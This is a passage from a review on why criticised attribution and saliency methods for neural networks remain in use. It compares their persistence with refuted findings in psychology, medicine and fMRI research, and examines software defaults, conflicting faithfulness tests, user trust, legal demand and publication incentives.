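| Predicting errors or telling similar classes apart | Chandrasekaran and colleagues and Colin and colleagues: no significant benefit | Not justified; feedback on the model's actual answers works better |
| Confirming a visible cue that the developer suspects | Adebayo and colleagues in 2022: maps highlight the cue, but also when the model ignores it | Weak evidence alone; add or remove the cue and run the model |
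| Finding an unknown cue | Adebayo and colleagues in 2022: users did not reject the faulty model | A quick look is harmless, but a clean map is no reassurance |
| Finding mislabelled training images | Adebayo and colleagues in 2020: maps barely change | Not justified |
| Working out how a model combines features | Kim and colleagues: all methods do worse than with a single feature | Not justified; test the combinations directly |
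| Locating disease | Arun and colleagues and Saporta and colleagues: worse than trained detectors and radiologists | At most a rough pointer where no marked images exist; otherwise train a detector |

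## How fast do other sciences give up refuted findings and methods?

Nobody has tracked the use of attribution methods before and after the critiques, but researchers have done similar studies in psychology, economics, medicine and brain imaging. People in those fields had to give up claims, practices or methods. Most of the evidence is about claims, such as "self-control runs out with use". A claim exists mainly in papers, and researchers abandon it when they stop asserting it. A practice is something people do for its results, such as putting a stent in a narrowed artery. A method is a tool for producing new findings, so anyone who keeps using a bad one keeps adding errors to the literature. Saliency maps come from methods, though they become part of a practice when a hospital relies on them.

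### Psychology after four failed replications

A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether the result recurs. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four cases where the replication was much stronger evidence than the original study. Groups of laboratories had registered their plans in advance, tested between 23 and 211 times as many people as the original studies, and found almost no effect.

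The most cited case was ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply. The original 1998 experiment had 67 participants and found an effect of about two standard deviations. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. The other cases concerned whether facial expressions affect emotions, and whether brief exposure to money or the American flag changes people's political and economic views.

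Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 papers that cited the original studies, published either in the year before the replication or in the years after it. For the 1998 ego depletion experiment, the share of favourable citations barely changed, from 79% to 77%. For the facial expressions study, it fell from 88% to 78%, while unfavourable citations rose from zero to 7%.

Of the papers that cited the 1998 experiment, 80% in 2017 and 82% in 2019 did not cite its replication. Among papers that cited the facial-expression study, the share that omitted its replication fell from 87% to 59%. This is citation bias, which means citing work that supports a claim and leaving out work that contradicts it. Some authors may not have known about the replications.

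The one exception was a little-cited 2014 study on which the laboratories had based their ego depletion task. More than 88% of the papers that cited this study also cited the replication. Probably only people who followed the subject closely knew of the 2014 study.

Of the 127 papers that cited both an original study and its replication, 60 still cited the original favourably. Of those 60, 31 included some argument in its defence and 29 did not. The usual defence was that the replication had differed from the original in some way that mattered. This can be a fair point, as *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes replications from another project that failed because of problems in their own data. Citing the original without mentioning the replication is harder to justify.

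These figures cover only three to five years and leave out researchers who moved to another topic. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* mentions anecdotal evidence that research on social priming, which includes the money and flag studies, shrank rapidly after widespread failures to replicate. A claim can therefore lose most of its supporters even if the few papers that still discuss it remain favourable.

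### Larger counts of citations

Other researchers have used larger samples and mostly counted citations without reading them. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that a large replication project had tested by 2015. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) used 95 replications from the same project and found little change in citations, but because the samples overlap, this is not independent confirmation. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) added papers from economics and from the journals Nature and Science. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) studied economics alone, and *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) covered only papers that had failed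 to replicate.

| Study | Replicated papers | Comparison | Citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hippel | 98 | Papers that replicated successfully | 5% to 9% fewer, not statistically significant |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 | Papers that replicated successfully | No significant change in the gap between the groups |
| Coupé and Reed | 204, of which 111 failed | Papers with similar citation histories that nobody had replicated | No evidence of a fall |
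| Clark and colleagues | 228, all failed | The same papers' expected trend | 14% fewer |

The comparison matters because citations rise and fall with age whether or not anyone refutes a paper. Coupé and Reed chose comparison papers by adding up the differences in each year before the replication:

difference = Σ over years |citations of comparison paper − citations of replicated paper|

Suppose a replicated paper had 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years. A paper with 2, 6 and 7 citations is a better match for it than a paper with 1, 4 and 10, because the yearly differences add up to 2 for the former and 4 for the latter, although all three papers have 15 citations in total.

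Clark and colleagues modelled how citations normally change as a paper ages, and estimated that a failed replication reduced a paper's citations from about 24 to 21 a year. They had no outside comparison, so part of that fall could be due to psychologists' growing distrust of small experiments in the same period. Von Hippel's smaller sample could easily have missed an effect of this size, so the two results are compatible. Failed replications seem to reduce citations a little in psychology, and perhaps not at all in economics.

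Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that by the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. After the replications appeared, this gap shrank by only about one citation a year, which could have been chance. In a sample of the later citations, 12% acknowledged the failure to replicate.

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), a blog post that takes its title from the paper, criticises the press release for turning 153 more citations into "153 times more". It also objects to classifying papers as replicable or nonreplicable by whether a single replication reached statistical significance. A commenter suggests that the replicators may have picked famous papers they expected to fail, which would link failure with citations even if no such link existed in general. Serra-Garcia and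 Gneezy had tried to avoid this by using projects with objective rules for selecting papers. These objections weaken the claim that unreliable findings attract more citations much more than they weaken the finding that most later papers did not mention the failure.

### Critical letters and retractions

Besides replications, journals publish letters that criticise a particular paper's methods or interpretation. In *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 such letters from Nature, Science, PNAS and the Physical Review journals. They found no evidence that a letter changed how often other researchers cited the criticised paper. In a sample they read, only 65% of the PNAS letters were genuine criticism, which may have diluted any effect in that journal.

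The letters received only a small fraction of the citations that the papers they criticised did. Most of the citations to the letters came from researchers in similar fields, while more distant communities overlooked them. Similarly, machine learning researchers dismissed guided backpropagation, but some heart and brain researchers still use it.

Retraction has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two estimates from biomedicine that retracted papers received 65% and 69% fewer citations a year than comparable papers. But journals retract papers only for misconduct or serious error, so a milder warning might have a much smaller effect.

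Even retraction does not stop favourable citations. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* describes an earlier study of retracted papers from several fields. Eight of the papers contained manipulated data or images, and of the later citations to those eight, 83% were positive and 5% were negative. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* (2024) reports that of 792 retracted papers that had been cited, 238 had more citations after retraction than before. This figure is weak evidence that retraction has no effect, because a paper retracted early has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

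### How contradicted claims keep their support

Some claims keep their support for a decade or more. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined citations of two observational studies from 1993 that linked vitamin E to major benefits for the heart. Large randomised trials later contradicted both studies. More than half of the articles that cited them in 2005 were still favourable, according to HealthDay's news report *Observational Studies Often Overshadow Clinical Research*. Some defenders of vitamin E argued that the trials had involved different patients or treatments. Articles that still supported beta-carotene, another supplement that had failed in trials, did not discuss the contrary evidence.

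*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps the citations behind a claim that the protein beta amyloid is involved in a muscle disease. Researchers cited the supporting papers heavily and ignored several that contradicted the claim. The paper also describes amplification, in which papers without new data repeat a claim until it seems well supported, and invention, in which a hypothesis comes to be treated as fact through repeated citation.

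A later analysis found the same pattern in 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Treasure (2014) recounts in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* that a 1980 paper that questioned whether the operation prolongs life received two citations, although it was the only one with a comparison group. A 1944 lecture with almost no bearing on the question received 14. Treasure was not a neutral observer, since he is a surgeon who had already challenged the operation. The surgery was also unproven at the time rather than refuted.

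Authors may even cite a refutation as support for the claim it refutes. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, studied three well-known critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know that someone is observing them. The idea comes from experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, and the critics argued that those experiments provided little or no evidence for it. Letrud and Hernes read 613 articles that cited the critiques:

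- 468 treated the effect as real
- 105 were neutral
- 40 rejected it

In 404 of the 468, the authors cited the critique as if it supported the effect. Most did this implicitly, by citing it when they explained how they had avoided the Hawthorne effect in their own research. Letrud and Hernes suspect that many had either not read the critique or not understood it. Careless citation is common in general. *Beware 'persuasive communication devices' when writing and reading scientific articles* (2023) mentions an estimate that about a quarter of the articles cited in leading general science journals do not fully support the statement they are cited for.

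The 40 articles that rejected the effect probably reflect only a small part of the critiques' influence, because a researcher who is convinced that the Hawthorne effect does not exist has no reason to mention it. Any count for attribution methods has the same problem. Someone who gives up guided backpropagation after reading a critique will usually just use another method and cite neither guided backpropagation nor the critique.

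### Medical treatments that failed their trials

Medical researchers can count how often a treatment is used as well as how often a study is cited, and they have many contradicted practices to study. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites a review of 1,344 articles about medical practices. In 363 of these, researchers had tested existing standard care, and 146 of the 363 (40%) contradicted it.

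Doctors may cut back on a refuted practice only briefly, as they did with stents for stable angina, a predictable form of chest pain. In 2007, the large COURAGE trial found that routine use of stents was no better for these patients than starting with drugs and other medical treatment. The number of these procedures in the United States fell by 13% over the following month, but was back to its earlier level by 2010. Measuring the response only in the first month would have wrongly suggested that cardiologists were giving up the practice.

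Defenders of stents criticised the trial's choice of patients and its statistical power. Some also published analyses that combined these patients with others who had more to gain from a stent. A 2012 trial then seemed to support the practice, because stents reduced the need for later procedures, though not deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Prasad and Ioannidis point out that the two trials had nearly the same result. Doctors had to place 12 stents to avoid one later procedure in the old trial and 10 in the new one.

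Some practices survive because they seem harmless. Many hospitals require staff to wear gowns and gloves around patients who carry resistant bacteria, although two randomised trials failed to show that this reduces transmission. Prasad and Ioannidis quote a commentator who thought the decision should depend more on evidence of harm than on evidence of benefit. People who defend saliency maps as a harmless first look make a similar argument. The counterargument in medicine is that useless precautions cost money and may distract hospitals from better ones.

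The fastest correction in Prasad and Ioannidis's account happened before the practice had spread. In 2005 US regulators approved a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain, on thin evidence. From 2006 Medicare, the public insurance programme, covered it only for patients in a randomised trial. When the trial reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had died or had a stroke within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment alone. By then only a few hundred Americans had received the stent, so doctors had little to give up.

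Medical researchers call the process of giving up an established practice de-adoption, or de-implementation. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 109 publications on it. Estimates in those publications of how common low-value practices are ranged from 16% to 46%. De-adoption was most likely when someone actively worked to change what doctors did. However, only one of the 109 was a randomised trial, so the evidence for any particular strategy is limited. Only two discussed how to stop an abandoned practice from coming back, as happened with stents.

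### The dead salmon and brain imaging

The closest parallel to attribution methods is a statistical shortcut in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). An fMRI scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers test whether each voxel responded to a task and show the results as coloured patches on a picture of the brain. Like saliency maps, these pictures can look convincing even when they are wrong.

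In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. They tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, and 16 of them appeared to be active. Even with no brain activity at all, the expected number of false positives was

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

When Bennett and colleagues applied standard corrections for the number of tests, the activity disappeared. The scan was a null baseline, the result a method gives when there is nothing to find. Researchers have since used its name for similar results in AI.

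Corrections for multiple comparisons were not new, and the main software packages already offered them. But Bennett and colleagues estimated that 25% to 40% of fMRI papers in leading journals in 2008 had not used any. When Andy Yeung surveyed 388 fMRI papers from 2017, about 4% had not. The two surveys covered different journals, and several journals had issued guidelines in the meantime, so the drop was not all due to the salmon study. Still, this is a large change in practice within nine years.

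A second problem proved harder to fix. Many researchers corrected for the number of tests by marking every voxel that passed a first threshold, then checking whether any cluster of neighbouring marked voxels was larger than expected by chance. In 2016 Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested this procedure on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, running about three million analyses as if the people had been performing tasks. A correct procedure would have produced a false positive in 5% of the analyses, but the three most popular software packages did so in up to 70%. False positives were much more common with a first threshold of p = 0.01 than with the stricter 0.001.

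Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results cast doubt on about 40,000 studies. They later withdrew that figure, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had the most serious form of the problem. The developers of AFNI, one of the three packages, fixed a 15-year-old bug and added a more realistic model of the noise in neighbouring voxels.

Users changed more slowly than the software. In Yeung's sample, 270 papers from 2017 used clusters, and 142 (53%) had a first threshold more lenient than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with about 61% in an earlier survey. Many of the 2017 papers must have been under way before the critique appeared, so a later survey might show a larger fall. Reviewers could also catch a missing correction more easily than a lenient threshold. They could see from the methods section whether a paper had used any correction, but to catch a lenient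 threshold they had to know which of several accepted settings was unsafe.

### Where the comparison with machine learning is weak

Testing is much easier in machine learning than in psychology or medicine. Repeating the ego depletion experiment took 23 laboratories, and doctors cannot run a clinical trial before deciding how to treat a patient. A randomisation test needs only a computer and the trained network, so someone who has never run one has less excuse than a psychologist or doctor who relies on an old result.

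The critique also came sooner in interpretability than in psychology. The large ego depletion replication came 18 years after the original experiment, and the one on facial expressions came 28 years after. Guided backpropagation was only four years old when Adebayo and colleagues published their critique, and integrated gradients was about one. Fewer careers depended on these methods, which should have made them easier to give up. But the rapid growth of interpretability research could easily hide a 14% fall in a paper's citations like the one in psychology.

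The most important difference may be whether a good substitute is available. Brain researchers could switch on a correction and keep the rest of their analysis. A user who replaces guided backpropagation with the plain gradient gets a noisier map, and one who edits the input and reruns the model gets an answer to a single question and no image to publish. Even a good substitute does not guarantee change, since cardiologists kept using stents when they already had drugs that worked as well.

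Finally, the critiques of attribution methods are less conclusive than a clinical trial such as COURAGE, which measured what happened to patients. The randomisation tests measured only a symptom of unfaithfulness. Continued use of guided backpropagation on ordinary image classifiers is comparable to the cases in psychology and medicine, but continued use of SHAP or Grad-CAM is not.

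## What keeps an unreliable method in use?

Saliency maps remain in use partly because they help with a few tasks, such as noticing that a classifier relies on the background. That does not explain why some medical researchers still use guided backpropagation, or why most papers that rely on SHAP or LIME never evaluate the explanations. Nobody appears to have followed users before and after a critique to see who gave up a method and why. The evidence comes instead from surveys of how people choose methods, experiments on how they read explanations, and a computer model of competing laboratories.

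The table lists six possible causes, from the best supported to the least.

| Possible cause | Evidence that it keeps methods in use |
|---|---|
| Software makes some methods the easy choice | Direct: users name it as a reason, in small samples |
| No test settles whether a method is faithful | Direct: tests conflict in many experiments, and users say they cannot check explanations |
| The explanations look right | Partly direct: experiments on trust, but none on continued use |
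| Laws and clients demand explanations | Mostly inference: the demand is real, but few users name the law as a reason |
| Nothing else does the same job as cheaply | Inference from costs, with some evidence against it |
| Publication rewards favour weak methods | Analogy with other sciences |

### Software makes some methods the easy choice

A researcher who wants to explain a classifier can install a free package and run one of its methods. The manual shows how to use the method but may not mention critiques of it, and citation bias makes the researcher less likely to find them elsewhere.

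In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had explained a trained model, asking each about a recent project. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing their method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten mentioned rigorous research and testing. Of nine other respondents, who used only models simple enough to read directly, six cited rigorous research. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the 34 people's answers are the most direct evidence on why people choose a method.

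Popularity can also lead people to trust a tool they don't understand. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. Each participant used either the SHAP package or InterpretML, which displays generalised additive models. These models add up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read them without an attribution method.

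The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One saw the jump, could not explain it and decided that it "makes sense" because the tool showed it so clearly. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six faults, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

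Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores for a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

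Kaur and colleagues assigned the tools, so their results show how people treat a popular tool once they have it, but not why they choose it. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about choice in their survey, but 24 of the 34 respondents worked in universities. The survey is also some evidence against a single default, because the respondents' 24 mentions of attribution methods covered 16 different methods.

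If software is what keeps a method in use, use should rise when a popular package adds the method and fall when the package removes it or displays a warning, even if nobody publishes anything new about it. None of the other causes predicts this pattern. Package release dates would make it fairly easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so. Mainali and Weber found that far more papers relied on SHAP than on LIME, although the two methods produce similar lists of scores and had about the same number of citations. Software may be part of the reason, because the SHAP package has a very fast routine for models built from decision trees, which are common in work with tabular data.

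### No test settles whether a method is faithful

In the same survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Better training would only partly solve this problem, because the available tests often contradict each other.

Many tests remove the parts of an input that received the highest scores and measure how far the model's output falls. But as with occlusion, the output may fall only because the altered input is unlike the training data. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed removing the highest-scoring pixels from the images, training a new network on the altered images and measuring how much accuracy falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen report in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) that several attribution methods did little better on this test than a random ranking of pixels.

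A defender of those methods can reasonably reply that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain, and that it may learn to use pixels the original network ignored. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and someone who can only query a model can't do it.

Poolpol and colleagues tested how much it matters how pixels are removed. They trained a network to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or clear, and drew maps with several methods. They then removed patches of each scan in the order given by the map and recorded the network's confidence. The score is the area under the confidence curve, so lower is better. The table shows three of the methods and three ways of removing a patch. "Hidden" means the network skips the patch in its internal calculations, so the scan itself does not change.

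| Order of removal | Black patches | White patches | Hidden patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order, probably because the patches were darker than anything in a real scan and disrupted the network's output wherever they were placed. When the network skipped the patches instead, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Someone who used only black patches would have concluded that HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM designed to be more faithful, was no better than a random order.

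However, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores whichever way the researchers removed patches, and only their order changed. The study covers a single task, and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

Other comparisons found stronger disagreement between measures. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures of faithfulness agreed no better than chance on where to rank occlusion. Occlusion, which alters whole regions of an image, did well on a test that does the same and worse on tests that altered a few pixels at a time. A method can therefore score better on a test that resembles it.

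*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method that scored higher than leading methods on existing measures. Good scores on the pixel-removal test do not identify the methods that help people, and Colin and colleagues found that two other common measures were no better at identifying them.

Some of these conflicts arise because the tests ask different questions. One measure that Shanklin and colleagues examine, called infidelity, treats the scores φ as a prediction of what happens when the input x changes by an amount I:

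infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

An attribution method can pass a test that matches what it is meant to measure and fail a test of something else. For the model f = 3a − 2b at a = 2 and b = 0, lowering a by 1, so that I = (1, 0), reduces the output by 3. The gradient, (3, −2), predicts a fall of 3, so its error is zero. Gradient times input, (6, 0), predicts a fall of 6, so its squared error is 9. But the scores from gradient times input add up to 6, which is the difference between the original output and the output at a = b = 0, while the gradient's scores add up to 1.

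Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not settle which changed inputs to compare, which model response counts in favour of the explanation, or how to combine the results. They think the purpose of an explanation can often justify these decisions. If so, part of the disagreement is harmless, but a user who has not settled on a purpose can find a test to support almost any method.

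### What users do when methods disagree

Users also see the methods disagree with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

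Krishna and colleagues turned what the data scientists meant by disagreement into measures. The two simplest compare the k features that each method scores highest:

feature agreement = number of features in both lists / k

rank agreement = number of features in the same position in both lists / k

Suppose one method lists income, debts and age, and another lists debts, income and savings. Two of the three features are in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so rank agreement is zero.

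"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods on four data sets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, but the rankings of whole regions from LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90.

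Feature agreement was higher on a dataset of criminal defendants, but this means little because the dataset has only seven features. Any two lists of five features must share at least three, and two random lists would share 3.6 on average.

Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed on the tabular data. That is what to expect if the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second measures contribution relative to a baseline. A user who knew this could choose the pair that suited the task.

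Few people seem to choose that way. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and gradient times input in only 7%. Of the reasons they gave, a third concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data.

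Fourteen of these participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as ease of implementation or good documentation, five had no way to decide, and only two used a measure of faithfulness. The often-repeated figure that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements arbitrarily or not at all therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people.

If unreliable methods stay in use because tests of them conflict, each side in a dispute should cite the test that favours it, and a method that fails every test should lose its users. The first prediction fits the debate among specialists. For example, Binder and colleagues defended guided backpropagation with an occlusion test after the method had failed the randomisation tests. But conflicting tests cannot be the main reason a method is used in papers that run no test, like most of those that Mainali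 and Weber reviewed. The researchers who wrote those papers may not know about the dispute.

### The explanations look right

Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that a striking picture gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they worry about maps that emphasise edges. Edges attract people's attention, so such maps give "the answer we wanted to hear" even when that answer is wrong.

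Critics also object that claims based on saliency maps are often too vague to be proved wrong. If a map of a cat highlights the ears, people conclude that the ears made the network answer "cat". If it highlights the whiskers instead, they can just as easily conclude that the whiskers did. The claim about the ears becomes testable if the researcher predicts that covering them will lower the "cat" score more than covering an equally large patch elsewhere, and agrees in advance to give up the claim if it does not. Without such a prediction, a researcher who looks through hundreds of maps will tend to remember and publish the convincing ones.

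Intuition is a poor substitute for a test because networks work with thousands of numbers at once. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of random points drawn from a bell curve. With one or two variables, most points lie near the centre, but with thousands, almost all of them lie in a thin shell far from it. Few people would guess this from the familiar picture of the curve.

This is an argument without measurements, but other researchers have collected some evidence for it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Five did no check but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what the respondents expected.

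Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people and showed about half of them some charts in which the feature names had been rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real ones. But they found the explanations just as reasonable, were no more likely to voice suspicions about the tool and were just as willing to deploy the model.

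People therefore reacted to the explanation's content, not just its appearance. But they doubted the model, even though the researchers had tampered only with the explanation. This could help a bad method survive, because users would credit the method when its output looks right and blame the model when it looks wrong. The experiment used charts of a table, and nobody has repeated it with saliency maps.

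If appearance keeps a method in use, methods that draw clean pictures should keep their users after a critique, and methods that draw ugly ones should lose users even if they pass every test. Comparing guided backpropagation with the plain gradient would test this well, because guided backpropagation draws much sharper maps but did much worse in the 2018 tests. Appearance cannot easily explain why SHAP is much more common than LIME, because both usually show their scores as simple bars.

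### Laws and clients demand explanations

US lenders must send refused applicants a notice with the reasons. A lender that uses a model nobody can interpret therefore needs some way to produce those reasons, even after attribution methods have been criticised.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that, for credit decisions, both the text of the rules and the purpose of the legislation require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. They therefore reject, in the case of credit, the common complaint that the law asks for an explanation without asking whether it is faithful. However, a requirement of accuracy does not specify how to test for it.

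Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing which reasons to give an applicant in a notice. It compares possible notices of a fixed length and picks the one whose reasons have the highest average score on a version of the Shapley value. The fixed length suits the form of the notice, but the mathematical properties of the Shapley value do not by themselves show that it is the right standard for an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues also cite earlier warnings that ambiguity allows companies to select explanations that are hard to contest.

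The bank's proposal shows that a legal duty can lead a company to an attribution method, but it is a single case. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only three of 34 respondents wanted explanations in order to comply with regulations. The share might be much higher among banks, but the survey hardly covers them because most respondents were academics.

Demand from clients and colleagues is better documented. Twenty of the 34 respondents wanted to increase trust, and for that purpose a plausible explanation works as well as a faithful one. Half of them were explaining a model to experts in other fields. The data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues used explanations with customers and managers, and some participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey planned to show the charts to a customer as a reason to deploy the model. Journal reviewers may also ask for heat maps, but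 nobody appears to have counted such requests.

If legal demand is the cause, use should rise when a new duty to explain decisions takes effect, mainly in the organisations the duty covers. Researchers could test this by comparing lenders with companies that use similar models but have no legal duty to give explanations. Demand can explain why people produce explanations at all, but it does much less to explain why someone would choose guided backpropagation over the plain gradient, since either would satisfy a client who wants a picture.

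### Nothing else does the same job as cheaply

A gradient map is quick to compute. Editing the input and rerunning the model is more reliable but can take thousands of runs, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' watermark example. Users who accept the criticism may therefore decide that a doubtful map is better than none. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that for many modern models, including large language models, explanations added after training are often the only tools available.

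Resource requirements do matter to users. Ten of the 34 respondents had trouble with the computing resources or data that their explanation method needed. But the survey did not cover whether they had rejected a method they knew was better because it needed too much of either, so the link between these requirements and continued use is an inference.

For tabular data, there is evidence against this cause. On new data, the generalised additive model that Kaur and colleagues used was right about 90.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the more complex model that the SHAP package explained. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's. In this case, a readable model would have made SHAP unnecessary without reducing accuracy. Of the nine people in the other survey who used only readable models, seven said the models had helped significantly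 with their goals and two said moderately. Some SHAP users presumably have a good substitute and do not use it, as happened with stents.

For images, there is often no readable model of similar accuracy, but people who use guided backpropagation have alternatives that take about as much computation. The plain gradient is noisier, but Grad-CAM produces clean maps, passed the 2018 tests and is in many of the same packages. Ragonesi and colleagues ran both Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on their heart data, so the lack of such an alternative cannot be why they used guided backpropagation.

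If people keep using a criticised method because the alternatives take too much effort or compute, we would expect them to abandon it soon after an easier replacement appears, and to keep it where there is none. Habit or the look of the method's results would not easily explain such a sudden switch.

### Publication rewards favour weak methods

Scientists who use quick, unreliable methods may publish more, get more of the available jobs and pass their methods on to their students. Smaldino and McElreath modelled this process in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) to explain why small samples persist in psychology and related fields, although statisticians have warned against them since 1962. They collected 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it had not improved in five decades.

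Their simulation has 100 laboratories. Each has a power W, which is the chance that it detects a true effect, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Careful work takes longer, so the chance that a laboratory starts a new study in any time step is

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

Effort also reduces false positives, which are reports of effects that do not exist. Their rate is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

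Higher power produces more false positives unless effort rises too. A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would detect every real effect but also get a false positive for every false hypothesis.

If one new hypothesis in ten is true, and laboratories can publish new results only if they are positive, the formulas give the following figures for a careful and a hasty laboratory, each with 80% power.

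| | Careful (e = 75) | Hasty (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per 100 time steps | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Publications per 100 time steps | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| True findings among them | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as much. It publishes slightly more true findings, because effort does not affect power in this model, but it also publishes many more false ones.

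After each time step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. Over many generations, the laboratories' effort falls towards the minimum, and most of the findings they publish are false. This happens without any laboratory cheating or trying to publish more, because hasty laboratories leave more successors.

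Smaldino and McElreath then added replication on very favourable terms. Laboratories could publish every replication for half the credit of a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned. Effort still collapsed, and making half of all studies replications only slowed the collapse.

This happens because successors come from the most successful laboratories, not the average ones. With enough replication, careful laboratories do better on average, but the most credit goes to some hasty laboratories whose false findings, by luck, nobody exposes.

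The outcome depends on what laboratories can vary. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true, and found that this promotes better science. One possible reason is that a laboratory gains much less from carelessness when more hypotheses are true. By the formulas above, if half of all new hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, the hasty laboratory would publish only 1.4 times as much as the careful one.

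For attribution methods, the equivalent of a positive result might be a convincing map. Guided backpropagation produces a clear map for almost any photograph, so a laboratory that uses it almost always has a figure to publish. A laboratory that tested its maps would have to discard some and would publish more slowly.

Machine learning seems to reward new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences, and 77% presented a new method as their main contribution, while only 11% reported a study with human participants. Leavitt and Morcos note that some critics used the faults they had found to design better methods, which later turned out to have serious limitations too. If a critique is harder to publish without a new method, these critics may have had little choice but to propose one.

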